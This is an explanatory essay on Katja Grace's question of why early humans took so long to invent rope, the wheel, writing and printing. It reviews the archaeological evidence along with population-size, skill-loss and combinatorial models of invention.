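# Katja Grace's "Why did everything take so long?" and the slow start of human technology

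## What Grace asked, and how old the inventions are

"Why did everything take so long?" is a short blog post by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which forecasts the progress of artificial intelligence. She published it in late December 2017 on her blog, Meteuphoric, and on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. In it, she asks why people much like us lived for tens of thousands of years without technology as simple as rope.

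Grace started from the claim that humans have been "behaviorally modern" for about 50,000 years. Archaeologists use the term for a set of habits, including symbolic art, planning and complex tools, that they take as signs of minds like ours. Grace compared that span with the dates of four inventions, quoted in a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (2024): rope 28,000 years ago, the wheel around 4000 BC, writing around 3000 BC and woodblock printing around AD 200. Rope is Grace's main example. Grace found it hard to imagine living a whole life in the wild without wanting rope, or wanting it for even a day without working out how to make a substitute. Yet people had apparently gone about a thousand lifetimes without doing so.

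The arithmetic is a little off. The period from 50,000 to 28,000 years ago lasted 22,000 years, so a thousand lifetimes would average 22 years each, which is closer to the length of a generation. At sixty years each, there would be about 370 lifetimes, though that still includes a great many people who had things to tie together.

A rough calculation shows how odd the wait looks. If only 10,000 people were alive at any time, they would have lived 220 million person-years over 22,000 years. If rope really took that long, the chance that a given person would invent it in a given year, and that the invention would last, was around one in 220 million. Anyone who thinks they could have invented rope in an afternoon has to doubt either the length of the wait or the assumption that rope was easy to invent, worth having and likely to spread.

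Readers doubted all of these. On December 31, 2017, Grace published a follow-up that sorted their suggestions and some of her own into ten groups. She did not rank them, and some contradict each other.

- Inventing is harder than it looks. Hindsight hides the details and the dead ends, and someone who has never seen rope may not notice the lack of it.
- People 50,000 years ago were not really modern: their brains were less capable, or they lacked basic concepts and outside aids to thought.
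- Inventions have prerequisites, as chariots need roads.
- Nobody can do much at all, even now.
- People were busy, or too poor to spend time on something that would pay off only later.
- Communication and records were bad, so inventions failed to spread, or spread and left no trace.
- New devices had social costs, for example by making their users look weak or lazy.
- There were few people, and so little thinking in total.
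- Most of these inventions had little value to hunter-gatherers, and trying new things could be fatal.
- Inventions come in orders. People may have soon used up what they could make from materials at hand, while each further layer had to wait until the one below it was common.

The puzzle is older than Grace's post. In 1996 the British archaeologist Colin Renfrew coined the term "sapient paradox" for the long gap between the appearance of modern minds and that of settled, technically complex societies. Grace's version is easier to overturn because it concerns a handful of objects, while Renfrew's concerns a whole way of life. A single find can move the earliest known date for rope by thousands of years, but archaeologists are unlikely to have missed 30,000 years of villages, which leave walls, floors and heaps of refuse.

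### The oldest find is a latest possible date

Archaeologists can date the oldest known example of something, but people may have started making it earlier. The gap may be small for stone tools, because stone lasts and people threw away a lot of it, but it can be enormous for anything made of plant fiber.

Grace's date for rope, 28,000 years ago, is a good example. A reader in an early MetaFilter discussion of her posts, *People in general are stupid in all domains, even now* (2018), traced it through Wikipedia to an article on spinning raw fibers, which suggests that it marks twisted thread rather than rope. *Direct evidence of Neanderthal fibre technology and its cognitive and behavioral implications* (Hardy, Moncel and colleagues, 2020) gives the same age for the earliest impressions of textiles on fired clay from Moravia, in today's Czech Republic. If Grace's date comes from those impressions,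 it is roughly when somebody pressed cloth into clay that was later fired. The weaving in the impressions is already complex, and Hardy and colleagues infer that the tradition began much earlier.

Wood also rarely survives. *An Unprecedented Trove of Ancient Wooden Tools Uncovered at a Rock Shelter* (Hashemi, 2026) reports that periodic flooding and minerals in the water preserved nearly 600 wooden objects or their imprints at Abric Romaní, a Neanderthal site in Spain, 13 of them clearly shaped by hand. At a site without that water, an excavator would probably have found only the stone and bone.

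### Cord and rope

The oldest known piece of string comes from Abri du Maras, a rock shelter in southeastern France. Hardy and colleagues found it stuck to the underside of a 60-millimeter stone flake, three meters below the modern surface. The string is about 6.2 millimeters long and half a millimeter wide. Under the microscope, they could see that someone had twisted three bundles of fiber in one direction and then twisted them together in the opposite direction, which keeps a cord from unravelling. The fibers come from the inner bark of a tree, probably a conifer. Samples from the same level gave ages between about 41,000 and 52,000 years, and the people who lived there were Neanderthals.

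Contamination is an obvious worry with a fragment this small. The excavators bagged the flake unwashed as soon as it came out of the ground, and the team compared the cord's fibers with 18 modern materials present at the dig and found no match. Because the cord lay beneath the flake, it must have entered the ground with the flake or before it. Hardy and colleagues also argue that making cord requires a grasp of pairs and sets, and a mental complexity like that of language. That is a lot to infer from six millimeters of cord, but the cord's date does not depend on the argument.

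Making rope from bark took deliberate work. The inner bark comes away most easily between early spring and early summer, and the maker then has to separate the fibers, which beating and soaking help to do, before twisting them. So the readers who said that rope is more ingenious than it looks had a point, though people were making it much earlier than Grace's date implied.

The next oldest cord remains that Hardy and colleagues list are three fragments from Ohalo II in Israel, about 19,000 years old. Their list has no surviving cord from the gap of at least 22,000 years between these fragments and the French cord, which is as long as the wait that puzzled Grace. Other kinds of evidence from that period show that people were making cord then.

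The best of that evidence is a mammoth-ivory baton that excavators recovered in pieces in 2015 at Hohle Fels, a cave in southwestern Germany. It is 20.4 centimeters long and has four holes, each with precise spiral grooves cut inside. Archaeologists had usually taken such batons for art or ritual objects. Conard and Rots (2024), in *Rope making in the Aurignacian of Central Europe*, tested whether this one was for making rope. They found more plant fibers on it than in the sediment around it, then built a replica and fed twisted bundles of cattail leaves through the holes. Teams of four or five people typically made five meters of strong rope in ten minutes.

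The experiment shows that the baton can make rope, but not that anyone used it that way. The baton's grooves are still sharp, and Conard and Rots think it was little used. A nearly identical baton from a neighboring cave, Geißenklösterle, has heavily worn grooves, which supports their case. They cannot date the Hohle Fels baton exactly, but place it between 35,000 and 40,000 years ago, probably toward the later end. They also note that thin rope needs no tool, since anyone can roll fibers between palm and thigh. A tool made for thick rope therefore suggests that people had long been making thin rope.

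Elsewhere the evidence is indirect. *The invisible plant technology of Prehistoric Southeast Asia* reports signs of basket and rope making at Tabon Cave in the Philippines from 39,000 to 33,000 years ago. In *Unveiling bast fiber production in Upper Paleolithic North China*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) examined 38 stone tools between 28,000 and 18,000 years old and used wear marks and microscopic remains to link 12 to fiber working. They still cite the Abri du Maras cord as the earliest direct evidence.

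A Neanderthal cord puts the skill at or near the start of Grace's 50,000 years, in a population that many people had thought less able than ours. It does not prove that our own ancestors had cord at the same date, but no evidence now supports a 22,000-year wait for rope.

### The wheel and writing

Grace's other dates are more reliable. Early wheels were wooden and could rot as cord does, so 4000 BC is also only the latest possible date for their invention. But wheeled vehicles can also leave ruts, clay models and pictures, so archaeologists would be unlikely to miss a people who relied on carts for 20,000 years. Someone may well have rolled a disc on a stick much earlier, but it would have been of little use without draft animals and roads.

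Writing has the firmest date, because its earliest known users in Mesopotamia wrote on clay, which lasts. But much older marks challenge that date. In February 2026 the linguist Christian Bentz and the archaeologist Ewa Dutkiewicz published an analysis of more than 3,000 signs on 260 Stone Age objects (Staatliche Museen zu Berlin, *Signs on Stone Age objects*, 2026). One of the objects is a small ivory plate from Geißenklösterle, about 40,000 years old, with a humanlike figure on one side and rows of dots on the other (Saarland University, 2026). Bentz and Dutkiewicz found that the sequences of signs were comparable, in complexity and in how much information they could carry, to the earliest proto-cuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, from around 3000 BC. According to the paper's summary, quoted in Language Log's *Conventional human signs 40,000 BP*, the makers also put denser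 sequences on figurines than on tools, which looks like a convention.

Critics reply, in Language Log's *Symbolic precursors to writing*, that the analysis cannot rule out plain decoration. This seems right, because a statistic of this sort measures how varied a sequence is, and an ornamental border can be as varied as a list of goods. Notched bones raise the same doubt. The science writer Kean, in *bonus notes*, mentions a 42,000-year-old baboon bone from Border Cave in South Africa whose marks may record numbers. If such marks were tallies or conventional signs, people had these 40,000 years ago and did not turn them into a script for another 35,000 years. That would make the delay stranger, since they already had one of the ingredients of writing.

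### Whether early minds were different

Grace's other premise is that the wait began 50,000 years ago. Several of the readers' suggestions imply that people did not yet have minds like ours then, so the real wait was shorter.

In its plainest form this is a claim about brains, and both the Neanderthal cord and geography count against it. People were living in Australia by around 50,000 years ago, largely cut off from everyone else, and their descendants have the same abilities as other humans. Any later improvement in the brain would have had to happen separately on several continents. One reader in the 2018 MetaFilter discussion called this group of suggestions "borderline racist" because it treats hunter-gatherers as dim. The reader cited Jared Diamond's remarks about helicopter pilots in New Guinea who grew up in villages with Stone Age technology.

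A milder form of the idea is that people's brains were fine but they lacked a few basic concepts. Grace's examples were abstraction and the thought of changing one's surroundings for the better. Someone who strips bark in the right season, soaks it and twists it in two directions is already doing something close to the second. Other concepts may have been missing, but we can't test that until somebody names one and says what trace its arrival would leave. The lack of outside aids such as writing is more likely to have slowed invention in general, though it can't by itself explain why writing came late.

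In her list, Grace credits the American psychologist Julian Jaynes with the idea that early people lacked self-awareness and original thought. Readers objected that this oversimplifies his theory. Jaynes proposed that people once experienced their own decisions as the voices of gods, and he applied this mainly to the early agricultural states. He dated the end of that condition to the second millennium BC, well after the invention of the wheel and writing. Even if he was right, which few specialists believe, people with such minds invented both, so the theory cannot explain the delay.

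Archaeologists have meanwhile moved away from the idea of a sudden cognitive revolution, which rested largely on European finds from around 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks made the first influential case against it in 2000, and Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will have renewed that case. According to the notes to *Revisiting the dawn of human cognition*, a podcast on the debate, there was no single turning point, modern thought has its origins across Africa, and humans have probably had the abilities for it for the last few hundred thousand years. The evidence includes seashells pierced for necklaces and ochre used for engraving, painting and sunblock.

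A late start for the modern mind would not be enough to explain why the wheel took so long. A skeptic could argue that a necklace demands less of a mind than a cart does, so full modernity may still have come late. But even if there was a revolution 50,000 years ago, the wheel took another 44,000 years.

If Scerri and Will are right, the wait is much longer. The table uses 300,000 years as a round figure for "a few hundred thousand".

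| Invention | Grace's date | Oldest evidence | Wait, if modern minds are 50,000 years old | Wait, if they are 300,000 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cord or rope | 28,000 years ago | 41,000–52,000 years ago (Hardy and colleagues) | at most 9,000 years | at most about 260,000 years |
| Wheel | about 4000 BC | no earlier find | about 44,000 years | about 294,000 years |
| Writing | about 3000 BC | no earlier script; disputed signs from 40,000 years ago | about 45,000 years | about 295,000 years |

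The waits given for cord are maximums, which new finds can only shorten. Cord could be as old as modern minds, or older, and we might never find the evidence. The date for writing could shift much less, and the wait for it has grown more than sixfold. If the mind itself had been holding invention back, a burst of invention should have followed the appearance of modern minds, but on either date for their appearance, none came for tens of thousands of years. That leaves causes outside the individual mind, starting with how many people there were to learn from.

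## How population size affects invention and the keeping of skills

A small population can hold technology back because it has fewer people to come up with ideas and because it can lose skills it already has. The suggestion on Grace's list that there was "little thinking in total" is about the shortage of ideas, and simple arithmetic can provide a first test of it.

### Counting the years of thought

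Suppose two million people were alive at any given time between 50,000 and 28,000 years ago. Over those 22,000 years, they would have lived 44 billion person-years. In the last hundred years, people have lived about 450 billion person-years, about ten times as many.

Two million may be too low. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer uses estimates of one million people in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. Steady growth between those dates would put the population at around three million during the wait for rope that Grace describes, which gives about 70 billion person-years. The early figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the last century would still have many more person-years.

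Small populations help a good deal in explaining why the wheel took so long. On Kremer's estimates, the 44,000-year wait for it amounted to about 155 billion person-years, as many as the world's population now lives in roughly twenty years. People today also have schools, libraries and paid researchers to help them invent things.

A small population does much less to explain a late invention of rope. Forty-four billion person-years is still a lot of time for someone to think of twisting fibers together. If rope really took that long and people lived to 40 on average, about one person in a billion would have invented it. That rate is plausible only if rope is extremely hard to think of, and the Neanderthal cord from France suggests that it isn't.

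### Kremer's model

Kremer built the link between people and ideas into a model of population over the last million years. It has four steps.

1. **Output.** With the amount of land fixed, output is A × p^a, where A is the level of technology, p is the population and a is a number below 1. Because a is below 1, each extra person adds less than the one before, and output per person falls as the population grows.
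2. **Population follows technology.** When people have more than they need to get by, their numbers grow until output per person is back where it was. If a is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3 percent more people.
3. **Technology follows population.** Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and others can use an invention at no further cost in inventing it. Technology therefore grows at a rate of g × p, where g is one person's productivity as an inventor.
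4. **The two together.** Population grows at a rate of g × p / (1 − a), so the growth rate is proportional to the population itself.

In Kremer's model, a population twice as large grows at twice the rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it differs from exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. A hyperbolic curve is flat for an extremely long time at first, but reaches infinity at a finite date. At the average rate between 300,000 and 25,000 BC, the population in Kremer's data would have taken about 158,000 years to double. At the rate of the 1960s, doubling took 34 years. The model produces a slow start without assuming that early people were less inventive than later ones.

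Kremer compared population growth rates with population size in 37 periods, and found that annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when longer periods were weighted more heavily. These results depend heavily on modern figures, but growth was speeding up long before industrialization. It averaged less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600.

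A harder problem is that estimates of early populations may already reflect assumptions about what early technology could support. Kremer considered this and thought any such bias in his main source would favor a different pattern, with population jumping after great inventions and leveling off between them.

He also had evidence from regions that were cut off from each other, which does not depend on the shape of a curve. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas largely separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. If more people means more ideas, the larger lands should have had more advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them after 1492.

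| Land | Area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

Larger regions had more advanced technology. Kremer ranks the Old World first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered with boomerangs and spear-throwers, which Tasmanians lacked. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a much smaller place near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

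If size made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited lands falling in this order would be 1 in 24. That is suggestive, but four cases are few, and they differ in more than size. The Old World had horses and oxen, for example. Tasmania may also have been more densely populated than mainland Australia, the opposite of what the model predicts.

The law eventually failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to past population and projected that it would become infinite on November 13, 2026. Under Kremer's estimate, a population starting at three billion in 1960 would become infinite in about 2023. The actual population is a little over eight billion. Growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has been falling since around 1970.

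The step in which population follows technology stopped holding. As people grew richer they had fewer children, so better technology raised incomes instead of population. Kremer allows for this in a fuller version of his model. The failure therefore does little to weaken his account of the Stone Age, when nobody was rich enough for this to reduce population growth.

The model has a different weakness as an answer to Grace's question, because it treats technology as a single quantity and so can't predict whether inventing rope should take a thousand years or fifty thousand.

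### How a small group can lose a skill

In Kremer's basic model, technology never declines. He mentions in a footnote that Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, but thinks such losses matter little for the world as a whole. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich takes them much more seriously in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004).

People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the sea closed the route between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. They hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs, and wore wallaby skins slung over their shoulders in a cool climate. Their ancestors seem to have had more kinds of tool. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found 3 stone tools per bone tool in deposits from 7,000 years ago, and 15 per bone tool in deposits from 4,000 years ago.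 Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago.

Henrich's explanation starts with a group of people learning a skill. Everyone tries to copy the best performer of the previous generation. Most do worse, but now and then somebody does better, through luck or a useful mistake, and becomes the person whom the next generation copies. The change in average skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

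- **Δz** is the change in the group's average skill.
- **α** is how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- **β** measures how widely the learners' results vary.
- **N** is the number of people learning from the same pool, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- **ε** is a constant, about 0.577. It comes from the Gumbel distribution, the lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses for the results.

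The term β(ε + ln N) is the expected distance between the most common result and the best one. A larger group has more chances of an outstanding learner, so its best result is better. Skill accumulates if this distance is greater than α, because the new best performer then beats the old one, and decays if it is smaller.

At the critical population size, the two balance. Setting Δz to zero gives α/β = ε + ln N, and therefore N = exp(α/β − ε). A group needs 12 learners when α/β is 3, about 616 when it is 7, and about 4,550 when it is 9. These ratios are illustrative, not measured from real crafts.

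If rope had a ratio of 7, a pool of 700 learners would slowly get better at making it and a pool of 500 would slowly get worse. Two million people divided into isolated pools of 500 could then have invented rope many times and lost it each time. Henrich's mechanism could therefore explain the long wait despite the 44 billion person-years, because keeping a skill depends on the size of each pool and hardly at all on the world total.

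The formula uses the logarithm of population size, which also limits the effect of a fall in numbers. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) gives Henrich's estimate that the Tasmanian population fell from 5,000 to 2,000. Under the formula, that fall lowers the ratio for the hardest skill the group can keep from 9.1 to 8.2, so skills with a ratio below 8.2 should have survived.

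Vaesen, a philosopher of technology, also tested how far the result depends on Henrich's assumptions. When he replaced the Gumbel distribution with an ordinary bell curve, small groups still lost skills, though only after a somewhat larger fall in population. The assumption that everyone copies the best performer makes skills harder to lose, so it is cautious for explaining the loss of skills in Tasmania but far too generous for explaining progress.

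In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used a well-known extension of the model to explain why art, new weapons and other signs of behavioral modernity appeared at different times in different regions. In their version, children learn from a parent and may then switch to a more skilled adult. Vaesen found that the effect of population vanished if children chose the second teacher at random or copied whatever was most common.

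### What the toolkits show

Powell and his colleagues estimated when each region reached the population density that Europe had at the start of its Upper Paleolithic, around 45,000 years ago. They checked whether the modern habits appeared at about that time. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues call the results mixed in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology* (2016). The dates matched in Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, northern or central Asia. Later genetic estimates suggest that the habits reached Europe when its population was at a historic low.

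The Tasmanian evidence for Henrich's model has held up less well. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) reports that bone points are the only artifact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder to make. Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills should be lost first.

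The contrast with the mainland was also smaller than Henrich thought. He wrote that mainland Australians had hundreds of additional tools, but Collard and colleagues traced that figure to a rough combined total for several peoples. In systematic counts of tools for getting food, the Tasmanians and the Tiwi of northern Australia each had 11, and three other Aboriginal groups had 13, 15 and 16.

The baskets are also relevant to Grace's question, because a few thousand people, isolated for some ten thousand years, kept up a craft that depends on working plant fiber. Cord probably did not need a larger population than that.

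Henrich and eight co-authors, including Boyd, replied to the critics the same year. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* defends the general theory and leaves Tasmania for a separate paper. The critics had argued that hunter-gatherers learn mainly from their parents. Henrich and his co-authors point out that the 2004 paper already covers this case. If people copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time, and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Skill changes more slowly, but the critical population size stays the same. The effect disappears only if nobody ever learns from someone more skilled who isn't their parent, and Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. Henrich's side has the stronger argument on this point.

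Comparisons between living or recent peoples are harder to judge. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) covers 40 farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the number of tool parts. Rainfall and temperature, used as stand-ins for the risk of running out of food, made no significant difference.

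Population size seems to matter less among hunter-gatherers. In their 2016 review, Collard and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. The two studies of food producers supported population size, but none of the six studies of hunter-gatherers did. Environmental risk usually predicted hunter-gatherers' toolkits, with people making more specialized equipment where food might fail. One study covered 85 groups in western North America. Another found that the variety of stone points in Texas over more than 12,000 years followed global temperature rather than population.

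Henrich's side objects that these studies counted the wrong thing. The model depends on how many people share knowledge, and a hunter-gatherer who visits other bands learns from far more people than a census of one group includes. Collard and colleagues answer that the same kind of census produced the positive result for farmers. That isn't decisive, because farmers stay put and a count of their own group may be a better guide to whom they learn from. But if the objection is right, the theory remains largely untested on hunter-gatherers, the kind of people Grace was asking about, until somebody measures contact directly.

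Collard and colleagues suggest that population size might start to matter only at around 12,000 people or more. The largest hunter-gatherer group in the early comparisons was about that size, and many of the farming groups were much larger. That would fit poorly with Henrich's equation, in which extra people help most when the group is small.

Experiments can at least control who learns from whom. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) had 570 people build virtual totem poles by combining materials into tools and tools into better tools. Among them were 53 pairs and 38 groups of four, who worked for 25 minutes and could look up recipes their partners had discovered. The groups of four scored higher than the pairs, but they also had twice as much total working time, so the result supports "more people, more ideas" better than it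 supports Henrich's account of decay.

Having more learners may also help less when the parts of a skill depend on each other. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, simulated groups of 10 and 500 individuals learning skills in which a change to one part could spoil another. The larger group still produced the most skilled individuals, but its average skill was no longer consistently higher as the parts became more interdependent. Small errors did more damage, and good teachers stood out less from everyone else.

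### Contact and faithful copying

If invention depends on the number of people sharing knowledge, contact between groups can help as much as births. Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, simulated a population of 50 that invented tools, combined them and sometimes lost them. It settled at about 40,000 tools, while the same population split into two isolated halves had about 8,000. The gap is this large partly because every combination of two major inventions counted as useful in the simulation, but the direction makes sense because people can't combine ideas they haven't encountered.

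In the simulation, occasional migrants set off bursts of invention, but the number of tools gradually fell again afterward. Frequent migration kept the number of tools permanently higher. So a few travelers could have mattered a great deal to small Stone Age groups, though their effects might not have lasted.

Better teaching can also make up for a small population. In Henrich's equation, lowering α/β from 9 to 7 cuts the critical population from 4,550 to 616, which helps as much as having about seven times as many learners. Derex and colleagues report that in earlier experiments people were more likely to build on each other's work when they could teach or talk.

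Exact copying reduces the usual loss, α, but it can also reduce the variation, β, that produces lucky improvements. If both fall by half, the critical population size stays the same, and a growing skill improves half as fast.

Conformity, or copying what most people do, similarly filters out one teacher's mistakes but also one inventor's improvement. Henrich and colleagues describe a mixed strategy that avoids much of the problem, in which a young hunter picks the three best hunters and copies what most of them do. They also cite experiments in which people relied more on copying successful people when one option clearly gave better results, and more on conformity when the goal was to match others. If Stone Age people learned in the same way, tradition would have been a serious obstacle mainly to inventions whose advantages were hard to see.

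## Missing prerequisites and weak incentives

Grace's readers suggested both missing prerequisites and weak incentives as obstacles to invention, and the wheel seems to have faced both. Even a large, well-connected population can't build a cart if nobody can make an axle, and it has little reason to try if it has nothing to pull the cart.

### The axle

In Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, the anthropologist David Anthony says the brilliant step was joining wheel and axle, and making them was also difficult. Unlike a rolling log, a cart needs a platform that doesn't turn with the wheels.

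Most of the trouble comes from friction where the axle rubs. On flat, hard ground, the pull needed to overcome this friction is roughly μ × W × r / R, where W is the load, μ measures the friction between the two surfaces, r is the radius of the axle and R is the radius of the wheel. With a wheel 60 centimeters across and an axle 6 centimeters thick, the pull is a tenth of what it takes to drag the same load over an equally rough surface. A thicker axle increases the pull, but a thinner one may snap, because the strength of a round rod grows with the cube of its thickness. The maker needs strong wood, a nearly round axle and a hole that fits it without gripping. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology on the blog The Roots of Progress, notes that this may have required metal tools and advanced carpentry.

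The idea of a disc turning with a shaft is much older than the cart. *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies* describes early spindle whorls, the small weights that keep a spindle turning while somebody spins thread. They date from about 6,000 years before the first known wheels. But a whorl carries no load, so its maker didn't have to solve the problem of the axle.

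A cart also has to be worth having. Craftspeople in ancient Mexico made small clay animals with working wheels but apparently never built carts, which they had no oxen or horses to pull. The historian Richard Bulliet has described how pack camels, which need no roads, replaced carts across much of the Middle East. Grace's follow-up, *why everything might have taken so long*, includes a similar suggestion, that crude solutions often do most of the job, so a better one adds less value.

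Bulliet also co-wrote a more recent paper on the wheel's origin. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* (Alacoque, Bulliet and James, 2024) proposes that the wheel developed through three major innovations, probably among Neolithic miners nearly 6,000 years ago. Miners could have pushed a cart themselves along a short, level track. If this theory is right, draft animals and good ground explain the spread of the wheel better than its invention. A structural calculation can show only which designs would have worked, so evidence that miners built them has to come from archaeology.

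### Printing

Movable type was useful only where there was demand for hundreds of copies. Around 1088, the Chinese scholar Shen Kuo wrote that the baked-clay type Bi Sheng had made some forty years earlier was slow for printing two or three copies but extremely fast for hundreds or thousands. Korean printers had metal type by 1377, and in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, published on The Roots of Progress, Crawford cites the Korean press as an invention that lacked a market. Chinese and Korean printers also needed thousands of different characters, while European printers could manage with a few hundred.

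Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz around 1450. The idea of movable type was four centuries old by then, but a business that could pay for it was new. Historians have usually credited him with the hand mold, a device for casting letters of exactly the same height. This became less certain in 2001, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Paul Needham reported that copies of the same letter in his early printing vary too much to have come from one reusable mold. The evidence for the economic conditions is better. Germany had had a paper mill since 1390, and paper made large print runs far cheaper than parchment would have. A notary's record of a lawsuit in 1455 shows that Johann Fust had made Gutenberg two loans of 800 gulden each.

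### Inventions made from other inventions

Missing prerequisites may also have slowed invention in general. If people make new things by altering or combining what they already have, those who have few things can't make many new ones. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to explain the Industrial Revolution. One of its examples is the airplane, which combined the glider with the internal combustion engine.

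Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, worked out the mathematics. In the simplest version of their model, every set of i existing items produces a new item at a rate of Pα^i. P is the overall ease of inventing, and α is a small number that makes larger combinations less likely to work. Adding up all the possible sets of n items gives the total rate of invention:

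P × ((1 + α)^n − 1)

The expected wait for the next item is one divided by this rate. Steel and his colleagues give an example that starts with 10 items, with α = 0.01 and P = 1. The number of items becomes infinite after 241.7 units of time on average, and the table breaks down that time.

| Items | New items per unit of time | Expected time left until the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 241.7 |
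| 20 | 0.22 | 174.4 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 94.9 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 46.7 |
| 200 | 6.32 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 0.005 |

In the model, about 195 of the 241.7 time units pass before the hundredth item appears. The first ten new items take 67 units, and the ten that bring the total to 100 take about 6. Early on, nearly all new items come from altering single items. Combinations overtake alterations only at about 130 items, and growth soon becomes explosive. This takeoff happens without anyone in the model becoming cleverer and without any special event just before it.

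The model therefore explains why history might have a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. The wait is proportional to 1/P, so it doubles to 483 units when P is a half. Nobody has measured P for the Stone Age, so the model doesn't explain the dates.

The example's curve also bends too sharply to match history. If the 241.7 units stood for 300,000 years, people would have reached their thousandth kind of item only six years before the explosion. Steel and colleagues estimate that people had perhaps thousands of kinds of tool 5,000 years ago. A smaller α would move the bend to a larger number of items, but choosing α to match history would make the match less impressive.

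Koppl and colleagues fitted their own version, in which people combine at most four goods at a time, to world output from AD 1 to 2015. They took population from historical estimates, and in their equations more people produce more output. Part of the rise in output therefore comes from population growth that the model doesn't explain, so the fit can't rule out Kremer's account, in which more people have more ideas. The two accounts are easy to combine, since P could rise with the number of people looking for new combinations. Steel and his colleagues point out that output per person has risen steeply too, but they accept that an outside change in the rate of invention could have produced the same curve.

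Koppl and his colleagues say that takeoff was certain to come eventually, but this depends on people keeping what they invent. When Steel and his colleagues let each item disappear at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, three of their ten simulations ended with no items. With 10 items, gains of 0.105 barely exceed losses of 0.1, so a run of bad luck can eliminate them all. With 100 items, gains are 1.7 and losses are 1, and the number of items usually explodes soon after. The small groups in Henrich's model, which lose skills for lack of good learners, would be at the low end of this range, where they could lose everything.

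Old inventions may also stop being useful as ingredients for new ones. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, found that if inventions lose their usefulness exponentially, growth settles to a constant number of inventions a year and never explodes. If usefulness fades more slowly, as a power law with exponent γ, an explosion requires each invention to combine more than 1/(1 − γ) earlier ones. This loss of usefulness probably matters more for modern technology than for the Stone Age, when cord and stone blades stayed useful for tens of thousands of years.

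Even the explosion is partly a product of the mathematics. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) show that if time moves in steps, the number of items grows enormously but never becomes infinite at a finite date. They also warn that dates estimated by fitting such curves depend heavily on the last observation. These objections don't affect the flat stretch at the beginning. But the model treats every pair of items as equally likely to combine, so it can't explain why people had cord so long before they had carts.

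### Improving something without understanding it

The combinatorial model assumes that people try things and keep what works. They might do this without knowing why it works, and Maxime Derex's group tested this idea in 2019 in an experiment with a wheel. The details here come from *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), in which Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated much of that experiment in Gothenburg.

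The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide toward or away from the hub, and it rolled one meter down a sloping track. Participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster and could see the previous person's last two settings and results. In one version they also passed on a short written theory. Afterward they judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

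The wheels in Derex's experiment became faster along the chains, to a maximum of 154 meters an hour, but the participants' scores on the test did not improve to match. Derex and his co-authors concluded that technologies such as the bow could have improved over generations without anyone understanding them. A second group, in Lyon, repeated part of the experiment and argued that technical reasoning did matter.

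Högberg and colleagues ran 18 chains with 90 people. Wheel speed rose by about 0.87 meters an hour with each attempt, or roughly 21 meters an hour over the 25 attempts in a chain. They scored the written theories from 0 to 4, and the average score rose by about 0.39 per generation over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but scores on the paired-wheel test were unrelated to theory scores or wheel speed. They concluded that the test was flawed because participants had practiced building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

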